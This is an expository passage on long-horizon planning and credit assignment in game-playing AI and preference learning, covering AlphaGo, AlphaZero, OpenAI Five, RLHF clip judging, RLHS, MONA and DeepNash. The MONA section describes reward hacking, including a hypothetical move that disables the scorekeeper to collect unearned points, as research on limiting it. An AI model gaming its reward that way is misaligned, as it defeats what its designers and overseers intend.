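In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was equally unlikely, at 1 in 10,000 by Google's estimate. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) places AlphaGo's mistake at move 79. Go players in the discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* suggested that the search had examined few continuations of Lee's move because its probability was so low. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told beSuccess that learning from self-play could leave "holes in its knowledge" that are hard to predict. The two explanations are compatible, because the search takes longer to reach a move with a low probability, and a wrong value estimate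 can then keep the search away from it.

AlphaGo then made several plainly bad moves, including moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily answer, and they either lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later options. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf suggests that these moves came from the way the search averages results. Kierulf develops the Go program SmartGo but did not work on AlphaGo, so this is an informed guess.

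Suppose ordinary play gives AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning. A threat lowers this to 8% if the opponent answers it, but raises it to 90% if the opponent ignores it. Any strong opponent will answer, so the threat is worth 8%. But if the search spends 5% of its visits on lines where the opponent ignores the threat, the average comes to 12.1%, and the threat looks better than ordinary play. Kierulf suggests using the opponent's best reply in such cases instead of an average.

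The same networks and search produced move 37 and move 87. An observer could not have told which one was sound from their strangeness alone.

### AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices

AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. In 2017, its developers released ten games from a 100-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines. Mackenzie (2017), in *How AlphaZero Wins*, studied three of them and found that in each, AlphaZero sacrificed a piece and did not gain the full benefit until at least 15 or 20 moves later. The developers had chosen the ten games from AlphaZero's 28 wins, so these games do not show how often its sacrifices succeeded.

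In the ninth game, AlphaZero gave up a bishop for a pawn on move 30. A four- or five-move sequence ensured it would not lose, and Stockfish could calculate that far too. The lasting benefit was that Black's remaining bishop was stuck behind its own pawns and, in Mackenzie's judgment, worth no more than a pawn. AlphaZero won on move 52.

Mackenzie gave the position to another engine, Rybka, which scored it as exactly even at 16 ply. He then restarted Rybka from the position on move 37, and it began to favor White only at 15 ply, a total of 31 ply after the sacrifice. This is a rough measure, because the restart assumed the moves actually played, but it suggests that the benefit lay far deeper than a conventional engine could search in the match's one minute per move.

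AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it probably did not calculate the whole advantage. It scored new positions with its value network. Mackenzie's article says that it played hundreds of random games from each position, but readers corrected this in the comments. One reader argued that the network had learned to give a low value to blocked pieces. If so, the sacrifice works as in take-or-invest, with a learned estimate replacing a payoff that the search never reaches.

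### When deeper search chooses worse

More search can also make decisions worse, even when the program knows the rules exactly. Researchers call this *look-ahead pathology*. In the 1980s, several of them found artificial games in which deeper minimax search chose worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that later work by Dana Nau and colleagues identified three conditions that make it more likely: many moves at each turn, neighboring positions with unrelated values, and a scoring formula with few distinct scores. The effect was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

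Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search. They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is either won or lost, and varied the *critical rate*, the chance that an alternative to a correct move turns a won position into a lost one. At a rate of 0 no move can be a mistake, while at a rate of 1 a winning player has only one correct move at each turn.

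Suppose that each position offers two moves, the critical rate is 1, and the program scores every position perfectly. After one move and a reply, the program is winning in 100% of the positions that follow the right move and 50% of those that follow the wrong one. Two ply later, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and two ply after that they are about 69% and 66%. A search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the scores therefore gets worse at distinguishing the two moves as it goes deeper. Minimax would still find the right move here, because it assumes best play instead of averaging.

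Nguyen and Ramanujan used imperfect scores modeled on Stockfish's and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 positions on 500 games for each setting. With a critical rate of 1, larger searches chose worse moves under every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many possible moves and the search explored them more evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Minimax search had the same problem when it relied on imperfect scores, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

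Using Stockfish's evaluations, Nguyen and Ramanujan found that about 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled were very unforgiving, with a critical rate above 0.9. But real games mix such positions with forgiving ones, whereas the artificial games keep the same rate throughout. It is therefore still unclear whether the effect matters in practice for programs like AlphaZero.

A related weakness is better established in chess. A *shallow trap* is a position in which the opponent has a short forced win. Nguyen and Ramanujan review earlier work which found that Monte Carlo tree search tends to misjudge such positions. If a move allows 30 replies and only one refutes it, 29 out of 30 evenly sampled replies will make the move look good. Given enough time, the search concentrates on the refutation, but the program may have to move before then.

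Search can also make play worse when the learned value function has errors. Hallak and Dalal (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, added tree search to trained Atari players and often got lower scores, even though the search had exact knowledge of future states and rewards. They attribute this to a mismatch between the play on which the values were trained and the play that the search produces. The search picks the line with the highest estimated score, but that estimate may be too high because the player rarely tried the line in training. Penalizing such lines often more than doubled the players' original scores, with no further training.

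### Search in stronger engines

Modern chess engines avoid most of the traps that caught early programs. Friedel describes a position in which many computers of the early 1980s threw away a win by giving up four pawns, one after another, trying to save a doomed rook. In 2020, he reported that current programs found a forced checkmate in 14 moves within a second or two. Strong engines now run on faster hardware, search forcing lines more deeply than quiet ones, and still use quiescence search. Since 2020, Stockfish has also used a neural network to score positions.

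This combination still fails in some positions. Friedel wrote in 2020 that certain positions were fairly simple for people but extremely difficult for engines. Mackenzie gives the example of a *fortress*, a blocked position in which one side has more pieces but cannot break through. A conventional engine may score that side as two or three pawns ahead. Searching further does little to correct the score, because the extra pieces are still on the board at the end of every line.

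## Training on short stretches of play

OpenAI Five did not use search to correct its value estimates, so any information it had about the later stages of a game had to come from training. But no learning update covered a whole fight, let alone a whole game.

| Stretch of play | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 0.13 seconds |
| Steps through which an update traced errors back | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
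| Slice of a game sent for training | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Objective horizon at the end of training, as step length ÷ (1 − γ) | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Whole game | about 20,000 | about 45 minutes |

Early in the project, OpenAI waited for each training game to finish before training the network on it. Berner and colleagues report that a game could take up to two hours to run, so the network had often gone through thousands of updates by the time the data arrived. Updates based on such old play were often useless or even destructive. In later tests, an extra lag of about eight versions of the network, or a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. OpenAI therefore sent play for training in 34-second segments while each game was still running.

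The 16-step limit concerns the network's memory. Training adjusts a neural network by tracing each error back through the calculations that produced it. When a network carries a memory from step to step, those calculations go back to the start of the game. OpenAI used *truncated backpropagation through time*, a common way to save computation, and stopped the trace after 16 steps.

### What crosses the edge of a slice

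A slice usually ends before the game does, so it leaves out later rewards. OpenAI's training replaced those rewards with the network's value estimate for the slice's last position, the same bootstrapping used in temporal-difference learning. In the take-or-invest example at γ = 0.9, a slice of five moves would contain the −1 for investing and four moves that pay nothing. It would end at position 5, which is worth 5.905. With an accurate estimate for that position, investing would score −1 + 0.9⁵ × 5.905 = 2.49, the same as when the learner sees the whole line. If the estimate were still zero, investing would score −1.

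OpenAI Five depended on this estimate even more. At its final γ of 0.99984, counting from a slice's first move, rewards within the 34-second slice carried only 4% of the total discount weight. The other 96% fell on later rewards, which entered the update through the value estimate at the end of the slice.

Training relied on estimates within the slice too. OpenAI used a standard method called *generalized advantage estimation*, which starts from the same difference as temporal-difference learning:

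δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then scores the move at step t by adding up these differences, with less weight on later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

OpenAI set λ to 0.95, which puts about 95% of the weight on the first eight seconds. If a tower falls three minutes after a move, that adds essentially nothing directly to the move's score. The move gets credit only if the value estimate rises within a few seconds, which requires the network to have learned from other games that such positions tend to lead to fallen towers. The short weighting is also why cutting games into slices did little harm. Berner and colleagues note that 256 steps is long compared with the stretch over which the method adds up differences.

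The network's memory passes from one step to the next during play, so it carries information from earlier stretches into the current one. Training, however, traces errors back no more than 16 steps. The network can hold a fact for minutes, but no update can trace a mistake back to its failure to store a fact a minute earlier. It may still learn to store such facts. A fact that improves the current value estimate is worth keeping for the next two seconds, and applying the same rule repeatedly can preserve it for much longer.

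Neither mechanism guarantees foresight, because the value estimates can be wrong and the memory can lose a fact before it becomes useful. The estimates also describe the future under the team's current style of play. If the team never follows up a won lane with an attack, winning the lane will look nearly worthless, even if a better team would profit from it.

### Lengthening the horizon

Berner and colleagues tested whether training could make use of distant rewards. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued training copies of it with different horizons, keeping one copy at 180 seconds for comparison. They started from a skilled agent because they expected only skilled players to plan over long horizons. The copies' win rate against the original agent rose with the horizon, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12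 minutes.

Berner and colleagues conclude that their training could assign credit accurately over those lengths of time. The result is evidence against the view that two-second updates prevent a system from taking later events into account. If the value estimates had been only noise for events ten minutes away, giving those events more weight should have made play worse, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with little data. OpenAI had far more data. In 2018, its system played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

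But we can't tell from the win rate which moves improved. A longer horizon also gives a distant win more weight in the training objective. A win ten minutes away has 4% of the weight of an immediate reward at a horizon of 180 seconds, but 43% at 12 minutes. The agent may have won more often partly because small gains along the way counted for less relative to winning, even if its plans did not get any longer.

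The last increase in OpenAI Five's horizon may not have been necessary. In 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Its horizon rose from 180 to 360 seconds, and it was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five before the planned increase to 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues list that increase among the changes that turned out not to matter. Rerun also benefited from settled rules and settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

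OpenAI's June 2018 post and its later paper measure the horizon differently and describe different training runs. The run that led to the match against the world champions began a few days after the post. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. At 0.133 seconds a step, 6,300 steps is the same 840 seconds.

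### What the system earned by giving up its safe lane

OpenAI Five often gave up its own safe lane to control the enemy's, which is the best-known sign of its long horizon. It learned this strategy without data from human games. Professional teams had adopted the same strategy only in the previous few years, and OpenAI quotes the commentator Blitz as saying he learned it after eight years of play.

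However, the rewards along the way make the strategy less farsighted than it looks. In the published list of rewards, destroying one of the enemy's outermost towers earns every hero on the team 2.25, while winning the game earns 5. Two-thirds of the reward for a tower arrives gradually as the tower loses health. Every reward except the one for winning also shrinks by 40% every ten minutes of the game.

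At the γ of 0.9997 that OpenAI reported in 2018, an outer tower that falls at minute 10 counts for about 0.69 in a decision made at minute 5, and a win at minute 45 counts for about 0.02, so the tower matters about 30 times as much. A system could learn to give up its safe lane for towers a few minutes away, with the final result having little effect on the choice.

The strategy might not have lowered the system's reward, even at first. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. If controlling the enemy's safe lane cost the opponents 500 gold, OpenAI Five's total reward rose by as much as if its own heroes had collected 500 gold. The total could therefore rise even while the team gave up some of its own gold.

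OpenAI also randomly assigned heroes to certain lanes at the start of each training game and penalized them for leaving before a randomly chosen time. This helped the system find unusual lane choices by giving it experience of arrangements it might not have tried otherwise.

Berner and colleagues say they modeled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantee of leaving the best strategy unchanged does not apply.

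Two experiments removed the intermediate rewards. In the one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI rewarded an agent only for winning or losing. The agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent with the usual rewards reached 90. In the five-player game, Berner and colleagues did the same with a horizon of one hour. That agent reached a rating of 155 on a different scale, where a hand-written program scores about 100 and the final OpenAI Five about 254. It seemed weaker early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

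These agents show that updates on short stretches of play can pass a final result back through a long game, though this takes a lot of data. Neither report states whether the agents gave up their safe lanes, which would have been the more direct test of that strategy.

### Predicting the next objective from the network's memory

Raiman and colleagues looked for plans inside OpenAI Five by training *decoders*, small neural networks that use the contents of its memory to predict later events, such as which enemy tower a hero will help destroy.

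The decoders learned from the same 34-second slices, so many of the events they had to predict happened after the slice ended. Raiman and colleagues solved this by bootstrapping. If a tower fell within the slice, the training target was 1 just before the fall and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. That gives 0.78 for a tower 30 seconds from falling and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away. If no tower fell within the slice, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaced the missing target.

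Researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the system played against itself. Decoders trained on later versions of the network predicted objectives earlier. Predictions of the team's own objectives were at their best by about version 10,000, while predictions of the opponents' objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000.

The predictions also tracked events in the 2019 games against the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an opposing hero came to defend it. Some predictions failed, including one of a hero's death, made shortly before the hero narrowly escaped.

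Raiman and colleagues found that the system's memory contained information about what would happen over the next 30 to 90 seconds. They conclude that it planned objectives that far ahead, but their results do not establish that this information caused its moves.

The same method predicted which of the team's own buildings the *opponents* would destroy. OpenAI Five was not planning those attacks, so a successful prediction could reflect either a forecast or a plan. The network computed both its value estimate and its moves from the same memory, and an accurate estimate of future reward depends on which towers are likely to fall. The memory would therefore contain such forecasts even if the part of the network that chose moves did not use them.

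A decoder might also pick up simpler clues. If five heroes are walking towards a damaged tower, their positions and the tower's health are enough for a good guess. Raiman and colleagues compared different versions of the network, but a comparison with decoders that saw only the current situation would have shown how much the memory added. Even that comparison would not show whether the stored information influences the network's moves. Testing this would require changing the information and seeing whether the moves changed with it.

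### A judge who sees only a clip

Rating a move from a short clip poses the same problem as a training update, whether a person or a program does it, because the clip ends before the game does. In a five-step clip of the take-or-invest example, taking gets a reward of +1, while investing gets −1 and then nothing for four steps. A judge who only adds up the rewards will prefer taking unless the clip includes the eleventh move, when the reward of 10 arrives. If the judge also counts the value of the position at the end of the five-step clip, investing comes to 2.49 and the judge prefers it.

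Judgments of this kind can replace a game's score in training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward for each step that would account for the answers. It assumed that the chance of preferring clip 1 depends on the total reward in each clip:

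P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / [exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)]

With totals of 1 for taking and −1 for investing, this gives an 88% chance that the judge prefers taking. While the reward network was learning, the player trained to maximize the rewards the network predicted, and the player's new games supplied more clips.

This arrangement saved a lot of human time. People answered each question in three to five seconds, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of their work. For eight simulated robotics tasks, they made 700 comparisons per task. They judged less than 1% of the play, or about 0.1% according to Christiano and colleagues' conference abstract. The method learned most of the tasks without access to the built-in score. With about an hour of feedback, it also learned behaviors with no built-in score, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

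Longer clips would have shown more of the consequences but taken longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many judgments as earlier work in which people judged whole runs, using less than ten times as much human time. Clips were significantly more useful than single moments, although people took hardly any longer to compare clips.

The player in this method could plan more than two seconds ahead. Suppose the judge compares clips only by adding up their rewards, and the reward network correctly learns −1 for investing, 0 for each waiting step and 10 for the final step. A player with a long enough objective horizon will then invest, even though the judge preferred taking to investing in every short clip of that choice. For the network to learn the final reward, the judge only needs to see the final step in some other clip. A short judging window causes problems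 when the judge never sees that step, or when the learner's model of how the judge chooses is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues ran into a mild form of hidden rewards in Atari games. To test their method, they sometimes replaced the human with a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. When points were rare, both clips often scored zero, and the program rated them equal even if one player was much closer to scoring. These ties never made up a large majority of the comparisons.

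### Adding up rewards or weighing the position

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people really judge clips by adding up the rewards. They call that sum the *partial return*. Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the play in a clip falls short of the best possible play. In a game without chance or discounting, it is

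regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

Here V* is the value of a position assuming the best play from then on. In the take-or-invest example with discounting at γ = 0.9, taking has a regret of 2.49 − 1 = 1.49, and investing has a regret of zero. With these regrets, the same kind of formula gives an 82% chance that the judge prefers investing.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the total reward for its clip, while the coming crash falls outside the other clip, so adding up the rewards favors the car that is about to crash.

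Knox and colleagues then asked people to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each step on the road subtracted 1 or 2. Coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. The participants first learned the rules and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

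Regret predicted people's judgments better than partial return did. On a standard measure of error, where pure guessing scores 0.69, regret scored 0.57 and partial return 0.62. This means that the regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the partial return model. The difference was modest, and much of people's choice remained unexplained. But when the difference in rewards between two clips was held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip whose position had improved more.

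Regret also had the advantage in training. With only about 18 to 90 judgments, it led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually still scored slightly higher. Partial return's results depended on a second batch of clips that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve them. Without that batch, partial return produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

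Some mistakes would remain even with unlimited judgments. Knox and colleagues show how to build, for any clip length, a game in which the answers of a judge who adds up rewards don't reveal the best choice. For four-step clips, suppose a player can either quit and lose 10 points or walk a five-step path. If each step loses 1.9 points, walking loses 9.5 and is the better choice. If each step loses 2.1, walking loses 10.5 and is worse. But a four-step clip includes only 7.6 or 8.4 points of that loss, so a judge who always picks the higher total prefers walking in both games. Because the judge's answers are the same, no learner can tell from them which choice is right. Occasional errors by the judge would help, because their frequency would indicate how close the totals were.

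Adding the same amount to the reward for every step leaves the difference between two clips of equal length unchanged, but it can change the best behavior. If a van loses 1 per step until it reaches its destination, adding 2 turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the van should keep driving forever. The learner cannot tell from judgments based on partial return whether the van should reach its destination or keep driving, and errors in those judgments do not help. When a clip contains only one step, the learner also cannot infer the discount factor, which describes how much the judge cares about the future. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known systems for training language models on human preferences use such one-step clips.

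Regret avoids these problems because a change in the best strategy also changes which clips fall short of it. But it assumes people recognize good play when they see it. That assumption would have failed for the backgammon experts who favored slotting before TD-Gammon. Calculating regret also requires the best possible values for every reward function the learner considers. Recalculating these each time would take a lot of computation, so Knox and colleagues approximated them from a set of strategies worked out in advance.

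A learner can misinterpret how people judge short stretches of play and still choose good moves. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they added up rewards. The learner then treats each move's shortfall as its reward, which is 0 for investing and −1.49 for taking. If these values are exact, this is equivalent to potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so even a myopic player would choose correctly. Small errors could still matter in a long game, because a loop of moves that each scored slightly above zero would seem worth repeating forever.

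*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains in use partly because it is simpler, and that much existing research builds on it. It adds that the main method of training language models on preferences can be derived from either model.

### Showing the judge what happens next

A designer can show the judge more of what happens after a decision instead of relying on the judge's foresight. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, 2025) applies this idea to language models that act as consultants. In the usual method, people rate advice as soon as they receive it, before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, the evaluator first sees a simulated outcome of following the advice.

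In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this approach produced significantly more useful advice than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied. In the take-or-invest example, it would add six simulated moves to the five-step clip. The judge would then see the payoff of 10 and could prefer investing without estimating the value of position 5.

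The judge's rating now depends on the simulation, so a simulation that stops too early or predicts the wrong outcome will still mislead the judge. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture a process with many stages, and proposes that future versions adapt to the situation and to what the user does.

### Short optimization with farsighted approval

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) deliberately keeps the system's own horizon short and leaves the foresight to an overseer. At each step, the system maximizes only the sum of its immediate reward and an approval score, which the overseer sets by estimating how much the move improves future prospects.

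In the take-or-invest example, an overseer who understood the game would give investing an approval of 0.9 × 3.87 = 3.49. Adding the immediate −1 gives 2.49, so the system would invest without considering any later reward. Potential-based shaping gives the same numbers, but it is meant to leave the best strategy unchanged, whereas *MONA* deliberately prevents the system from learning some strategies that would earn more reward in the long run.

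*MONA* targets some forms of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose a player could make a harmless-looking move that disables the scorekeeper, then collect unearned points for the rest of the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the first move with those points and reinforce it. Under *MONA*, the move gets no credit for later points, so training would not reinforce it unless the overseer approved. The system could still learn a single move that exploits a mistake in the reward or simply looks good to the overseer. *MONA* leaves that risk in place because single-step hacking should be easier to deal with.

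The drawback is that the system's long-term play depends on the overseer's judgment. An overseer who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake would give it a low approval score, and that score would stay the same even if AlphaGo went on to win. The overseer could revise the scores after seeing which games were won, but that might bring back some of the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

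## What the player can see and remember

A player's observation window may cover only a fraction of a second of past play. This does not by itself stop the player from acting for a distant payoff, because the window limits only its view of the past. A short window hurts play only when something outside it still affects what happens next.

A chess player who takes over a game halfway through can find the best move from the board, plus a few facts such as whether the king has moved (which rules out castling) and which positions have already occurred. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, define a state as a summary that contains everything relevant to future play. If each observation contains the whole state, remembering earlier ones doesn't help the player, however far ahead the player's objective extends.

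### Four frames of Breakout

DeepMind's DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen, with an observation window much shorter than its reward horizon. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015) describes a network that chose each action from four recent frames. DQN acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so its window covered about a quarter of a second. Its discount factor was 0.99 per action, so a reward's weight halved with every 69 actions of delay, or 4.6 seconds. That half-life is about 17 times as long as the observation window.

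In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel up one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it destroys many bricks before coming back. The network needed several frames as input because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. It did not need to remember digging the tunnel, because the gap stays on the screen. Its value estimate rose from about 17 to about 21 as the ball was about to break through. Digging gave up little immediate reward, since every brick removed also scored.

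DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before earning any points. DQN explored by occasionally choosing a random action, which almost never produces the whole sequence. It was like a take-or-invest player that has never seen the 10. The first room fits on one screen, so a longer memory would not have supplied the missing reward, and a longer objective horizon would not have helped until the player found a reward.

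Later agents support this diagnosis. In 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* described an agent that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. A version that still chose its actions from four frames scored above the human average. Go-Explore, which stored promising situations and returned to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points, against a human benchmark of about 4,750. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It combined a learned memory with rewards for novelty and an adjustable discount factor, so its success is weak evidence of what memory alone contributes.

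In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), Hausknecht and Stone tested a DQN-style player that saw one frame at a time and carried a memory from step to step. On ordinary Atari games, it had no systematic advantage over a player that saw four stacked frames. When they trained both players on complete screens and then blanked some frames during testing, the player with memory lost less performance.

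### A cue at the start of a corridor

Researchers often test memory with a corridor that ends in a fork. A sign at the entrance shows whether the reward lies to the left or the right. The player then walks L steps past identical walls and has to choose which way to turn.

Suppose a sign at the entrance to a corridor shows which way to turn at a fork L steps later. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. A player whose window reaches back fewer than L steps can't see the sign when it chooses, so its expected reward at the fork is 0.5. Raising the discount factor to 1 makes the player give the reward its full weight from the entrance onwards, but it still has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Searching further ahead doesn't help either, because without the sign, both branches have the same expected reward.

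The player needs to remember only one bit, left or right, to solve the task, however long the corridor is. If the corridor were wide enough for two lanes, the player could do without internal memory by walking on the left after a left sign and on the right after a right sign. Its position would then show which sign it had seen.

Remembering an early observation is a different ability from working out which early action led to a late reward, which is called long-term credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) tested the two separately. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned to use information from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. A player can therefore have an excellent memory and still fail to learn that an early sacrifice led to a later reward.

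### From history to belief

The corridor is *partially observable*, meaning that the current observation does not determine the state. An ideal player would keep a *belief state*, a probability for each state that the game could be in, given everything it has observed and done. After an action a and a new observation o, it updates those probabilities as follows:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

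Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, P is the chance of moving from s to s′, and Z is the chance of observing o in s′. The sum gives the probability of s′ before the observation is considered, and multiplying by Z weights it by how well s′ fits the observation. The ∝ means the player then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the corridor's sign is correct 80% of the time. One reading of "left" gives a belief of 80% that the reward is on the left. A second, independent reading of "left" raises the belief to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, while a second reading of "right" would return it to 50%. The player can then forget the individual readings, because the belief contains all the information from them that matters to the decision.

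Exact beliefs quickly become unmanageable in larger games. Zhang and Sandholm built a program called Obscuro for Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only its own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. The number of positions consistent with a player's observations can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink again within a few moves. Obscuro keeps the complete list, usually no more than a million positions, and samples at most a few hundred of them for analysis on each turn. It samples uniformly, ignoring how likely the opponent was to have played into each position. Obscuro still beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

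A belief about an opponent's pieces also depends on how the opponent plays. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that a move's value depends partly on what the players would have done in other situations. If a player advances only its strong pieces, every advance reveals a strong piece. Good players therefore randomize, and an odd-looking move may be part of the policy because it keeps the player unpredictable.

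### How long a window needs to be

A finite window works well when old information stops mattering. Kara and Yüksel gave a precise condition in 2022, in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*. Take any two states and the same action, and measure how much the probabilities for the next state overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Call the smallest such overlap δ_T. Let δ_Q be the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is that

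α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q)

must be less than 1. The bound on the loss from using a window of N steps, compared with remembering everything, then shrinks in proportion to αᴺ. With δ_T = 0.6 and δ_Q = 0.5, α is 0.6, and ten more steps of window cut the bound to 0.6% of its previous size.

The condition holds when the game keeps shuffling its state, so that different histories soon lead to much the same situation. Oddly, less informative observations make α smaller, because the comparison is with a player that has perfect memory but the same poor observations, and that player has less worth remembering.

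*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, assumes that observations keep correcting the player's beliefs, and does not require any shuffling. Whenever two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. A short window is then enough. Its length grows roughly with the logarithm of the game's size and of the accuracy required, but it must be much longer when the fraction is small.

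The corridor violates both conditions. The correct side never changes, so a "left" state and a "right" state never lead to the same next state. That makes δ_T zero and α at least 1. The walls also look the same in both cases, so nothing seen along the way corrects a wrong belief. In a corridor of 100 steps, the player's success stays at 50% as the window grows from 10 steps to 90, then jumps to 100% at the step that brings the sign into view. The conditions are sufficient for a short window to be good enough, but they aren't necessary, so a game that fails them may still need little memory.

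### Moves that buy information

A player with limited sight can also act to see more. In the version of take-or-invest where the investment succeeds only one time in four, a player that can't tell in advance whether it will succeed should take the reward of 1 at γ = 0.9.

If the game adds a third move, "look", the player can use one turn to find out whether this investment is good. After looking, the player invests in the one good case, for 2.49, and takes 1 in the other three. The average is 1.37, or 1.23 after a turn's discount. Looking is therefore the best first move as long as its penalty is less than 0.23, even though it earns nothing immediately and taking earns 1. At γ = 0.8 the good investment is worth only 0.07, so the player would take the 1 regardless of what it saw, and looking would be a waste even without a penalty.

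The result of the look also has to stay in the observation window until the player uses it. A player that forgot the result would have lost a turn and would face the same choice as before.

Programs with limited search depth can undervalue moves that gain information. Obscuro scores the last positions of its search with Stockfish, which assumes that both players can see the whole board, so information affects the score only if one side can exploit it before the search ends. Zhang and Sandholm also tried replacing Stockfish with a crude formula that counted only the material on the board and the number of squares each player could see. This version lost heavily to the full program but scored 55% against the previous best one. Because such a formula values visibility directly, the search can give up a piece to see more of the board.

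### Material against information in Stratego

In Stratego, players can trade material for information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Even a player who loses a piece learns the rank of an opposing one, so the gain from a battle is not only material, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) notes.

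DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes the network's input, which consists of its own pieces, the last 40 moves, and the ranks each piece could still hold based on the game so far. DeepNash does not search or keep an explicit belief about the opponent's pieces.

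In one game against a human, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, two of its stronger pieces. It had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while its opponent had revealed a 10, a 9, an 8 and two 7s. The network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and DeepNash won.

DeepMind's two accounts of this game describe DeepNash's losses differently. The technical paper says only that DeepNash had lost the pieces, while *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) says that it "sacrificed" them and could locate the opponent's strongest pieces as a result. The 70% estimate is good evidence that the network valued information, but it came after the losses, and a failed attack would have revealed the same pieces. To show that DeepNash gave up its pieces in exchange for information, one would need to know how the network rated its alternatives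 before each battle, and whether it would have kept the pieces if it could have learned the same ranks without losing any.

Another game gives clearer evidence of DeepNash giving up material to hide information. It could have captured a 6 with its 9, but that would have revealed the 9. Its policy gave the capture zero probability and split its choice among three other moves. Perolat and colleagues think it probably valued keeping the 9 hidden more than capturing the 6.

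DeepNash also used its opponent's limited view. It used a Scout, a weak piece whose rank the opponent did not know, to chase a piece it knew was an 8. The opponent apparently took the Scout for a 10 and tried to ambush it with the Spy, the only piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it. The Spy lost to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues call this a bluff but say they are describing the play as a human observer naturally would. The network could have learned through self-play that such chases tend to work, without separately calculating what the opponent believed.

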